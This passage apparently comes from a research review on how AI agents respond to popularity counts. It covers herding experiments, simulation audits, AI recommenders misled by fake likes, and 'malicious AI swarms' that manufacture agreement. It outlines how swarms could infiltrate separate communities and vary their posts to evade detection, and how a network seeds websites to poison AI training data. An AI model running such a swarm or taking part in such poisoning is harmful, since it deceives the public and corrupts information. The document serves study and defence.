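| Other models | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

The most extreme case was Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. Under strong influence, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity almost perfectly (0.998), while independent choices hardly predicted it (0.118). Someone who controlled those 30 agents, about 4 per cent of the total, could probably have chosen the winning songs. This is an extrapolation, since the experiment included no planted false recommendations.

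Herding explains only part of the high correlations for the first 30 agents. Agents that run on the same model tend to like the same songs, so early choices would partly predict later ones even if no agent saw any counts. Thirty agents could also make up to 120 recommendations, while 30 Music Lab visitors made only about 34 downloads, so predictions from the human data were noisier.

Fifteen of the 16 human worlds corrected themselves towards independent preferences. Some AI worlds moved towards those preferences and others moved away, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. This lack of consistent correction matters most for models like Gemma 3 4B, whose popular songs were only weakly related to its independent choices, because a world that already matches independent preferences has little to correct. Longer runs might have produced some correction.

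More capable models generally herded less, though greater capability didn't guarantee self-correction. A model's score on a broad index of capability had a correlation of −0.85 with its divergence under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, where the evidence was borderline (p = 0.051). These figures come from only 13 models, which also differ in size, training and whether they reason. The newest models weren't included, and they should herd less if the trend continues.

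### Why the human comparison is rough

Nobody has given people the same task as the AI agents, so the differences between how people and agents behaved may come partly from the task. Music Lab visitors heard songs by real bands, while the agents read lyrics that Hashemi and colleagues had generated with AI. Without a tune or a singer, the agents may have had less reason to prefer one song to another, which would make the counts more influential.

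The agents also decided whether to recommend a song to others, while the visitors decided whether to download it for themselves. Earlier recommendations are relevant to what other people might like, so an agent could reasonably give them weight even if it disliked the song. Visitors could try as many songs as they wanted, but agents had to pick exactly four. When the researchers let agents pick 12, divergence and unpredictability fell, although the main differences between models remained.

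The layouts also differed under weak influence, where people saw a grid and agents saw a list in random order. When shown a list without counts, people strongly favoured songs near the top, while most models picked about equally from the whole list. Removing this effect of position would therefore make people look less susceptible to the counts and widen the gap with AI. Hashemi and colleagues suggest testing this by putting the least popular songs first.

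How much these differences matter depends on the role the agents play. Researchers can use them as stand-ins for people, but fake counts might also mislead the agents themselves, and operators can use them to manufacture agreement. Findings about one of these roles may have little bearing on the others.

### Agents as stand-ins for people

Researchers would like to replace people with AI agents so that they can control a whole platform and record everything each user sees. *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (Peng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) simulated a day on a platform like Weibo with 558 agents, whose profiles and follower links came from real users. All the agents ran on a small version of the language model Qwen. Each time an agent became active, it saw about 7 to 33 posts with their current like and reshare counts, and could read, like, repost or quote a post.

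The agents engaged much more often with posts that already had more engagement, but the strength of this relationship depended on the prompt and the length of the feed. When the prompt didn't describe what users normally do, the coefficient for popularity fell from 4.6 in the shortest feeds to 3.8 in the longest. When the prompt described reposting as the usual way to pass something on, the coefficient rose from 5.1 to 8.0.

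Peng and colleagues take this as evidence that the agents respond to their circumstances instead of following the prompt rigidly. But it also means that a researcher can reverse a result by adding a short description of what is normal. The prompt gave the relative frequencies of likes, reposts and quotes without asking agents to engage more or less overall, yet it changed how often they engaged.

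The simulation also doesn't show that the counts caused the engagement, because the researchers let the counts build up naturally instead of assigning them at random. Every agent ran on the same model, so a post that appealed to one was likely to appeal to the others, even if none of them looked at the counts. Peng and colleagues could address this by randomising the counts, as experiments on mock feeds do.

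A broader objection is that agents may behave as they do because they recognise the experiment. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) reports an audit of 576 simulations from 350 papers. Given only the agents' instructions, six recent models correctly identified what a study was testing in 65 per cent of cases, and in about 84 per cent for studies of conformity and peer influence. A model trained on descriptions of classic conformity experiments may simply reproduce their known results.

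The audit also found that many researchers steer agents towards the behaviour they hope to observe. In one simulation of fake news, researchers prompted agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. After the auditors removed that instruction, the proportion of agents that believed the fake news fell from 56 to 33 per cent. On average, the six models classified half of the audited instructions as steering agents too much, but this estimate is uncertain because one model flagged 72 per cent of them and another only 27 per cent.

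The auditors repeated a 2025 experiment on herding by Cho and colleagues, who had told a language model how many others had chosen each answer to a question. In the new version, the model joined a round-table discussion and had to work out the others' opinions from what they wrote. It changed its answer less often, and in some set-ups the herding disappeared. Overall, the odds of changing an answer were 1.54 times as high when the model was given the counts. For example, if 30 per cent of agents changed their answer after a discussion, about 40 per cent would do so after seeing the counts.

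*The PIMMUR Principles* concludes that the original herding was probably an artefact of the design, but this goes too far for research on popularity cues. Someone scrolling through a feed often sees exactly what the agents in the original experiment saw, a number summarising what strangers have done. A discussion is a more realistic model of how people influence each other in a committee or a group of friends, but not of how they respond to a like count. The two versions may therefore measure responses to different kinds of social information.

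The AI Music Lab avoids some of the problems the audit describes. Its counts came from the agents' own choices, its prompts didn't tell agents to follow the crowd, and the researchers compared the results with human data. A model might still recognise the famous experiment on which the study is based. But recognition probably isn't the main cause of the herding, because it appears to be more common among newer models, and the more capable models in the AI Music Lab herded less.

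Even so, these simulations can't provide a realistic estimate of induced sharing. The AI Music Lab gave very different results depending on which model the researchers used, and they had no way of knowing in advance which model's results would be closest to people's. Agents are more useful for identifying which platform features might matter before testing them on humans.

### Agents as an audience for fake counts

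When AI agents are the audience, it no longer matters whether they resemble people. People already use AI systems to find products, summarise discussions and judge the quality of text. If such a system treats purchased likes as a sign of quality, it may mislead someone who never sees the like count.

Hashemi and colleagues review earlier experiments in which popularity cues influenced AI judges and AI product recommendations. They also describe a 2025 study of a question-answering platform in which language models shifted towards options that researchers had initially made to look popular. The AI Music Lab adds that such choices can feed back into the popularity count and influence the next agent.

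Other 2026 research they review suggests that groups of agents are poor at correcting each other. Qu and colleagues found that models abandoned right answers more when other agents agreed on a wrong one than they abandoned wrong answers when the others agreed on the right one. In a task involving misinformation, Han and colleagues found that adding connections among seven agents helped them agree sooner but increased the risk that they would confidently agree on something false. De Marzo and colleagues found that whole populations of agents could get stuck on an option that their members didn't prefer when asked alone, much as false leads became permanent in some experiments with people.

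Telling models to resist the crowd is only a partial solution. In Hussain and Nielbo's tests of 23 models, measures that made models better at resisting incorrect peers generally made them worse at learning from correct ones. Reasoning improved both abilities when a model could work out the answer itself, but the trade-off remained on factual questions and harder science questions.

A developer can remove the counts before the agent sees the page, a defence that a platform's users usually don't have. In the AI Music Lab's independent worlds, where agents saw no counts, two groups of agents running on the same model made almost the same choices overall. Removing the counts discards some genuine information, and it won't help if fake engagement has already determined which pages the agent receives. It also doesn't improve the model's own preferences. If one model advises millions of people,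 its errors can make them all act alike even though they aren't copying each other.

### Agents that manufacture agreement

An operator can also use AI agents to run the fake accounts. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could make coordinated campaigns much more effective. The paper defines a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across platforms.

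In 2016, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake accounts, posted extensively on Twitter about the US election. One per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that such operations were limited partly because they relied on human staff, who are expensive and can test only a few messages. A swarm could run many small experiments at once, drop the messages that fail and spread the ones that work.

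The swarm could then place agents in communities that have little contact with each other. Each agent would write in the style of its own community and like posts that support the same claim. Real users would see apparently unconnected people reaching the same conclusion and might take this as evidence that most people agree. Some would repeat the claim themselves. Because the agents would write different things at different times, they would be harder to detect with software that looks for identical or synchronised behaviour.

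Several parts of this argument fit the evidence about people. Infiltration was the most damaging tactic in Truong and colleagues' simulation, and an agent that talks to people over time is more likely to gain followers than an account that only reposts links. Under complex contagion, ten accounts that seem independent can succeed where one persistent account fails. Long-lived identities could also give people a reason to fit in, since they may care about the approval of a group member they have talked to for months, even if that member is software.

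The claim that users will change their opinions is weaker. In experiments on mock feeds, high like counts barely changed what people believed about familiar political subjects. A swarm might change opinions more on new issues, like those in Macy and colleagues' experiment. But if people come to expect swarms, they may discount any apparent agreement, as buyers do in some herding models. Schroeder and colleagues themselves expect trust to fall, and warn that users may turn to celebrities and established media while ordinary people lose their audience.

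Self-improvement may also be harder than it sounds. A swarm that learns from likes has to exclude likes from its own agents, or it will learn which messages they tend to like. It also has to recognise other operators' bots. A system that treated views as success would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the fake celebrity videos of 2026.

Schroeder and colleagues describe harms to democracy that may occur under certain conditions. They cite observed cases of AI use in politics, including deepfakes during the 2024 elections in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. They also describe a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda, which copies articles across hundreds of websites with few human readers, apparently so that AI developers will collect them as training data. These cases involve AI-made content or attempts to influence AI, but not independent agents that build agreement among themselves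 and adapt to their audience. The network of fake accounts that used ChatGPT in 2023 is closer to such a system because its accounts interacted with each other.

In a later paper, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) find no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are yet running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed operations first, in which people supply strategy, local knowledge and credible accounts while AI translates and writes large numbers of varied messages. In one state-backed campaign they cite, the operators published more articles after adopting AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility.

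Greater output from a swarm of AI agents doesn't necessarily lead people to share more. The effect of a swarm on human sharing would be even harder to measure than that of simpler bots, because when a swarm talks to people for months, its influence has no clear starting point.
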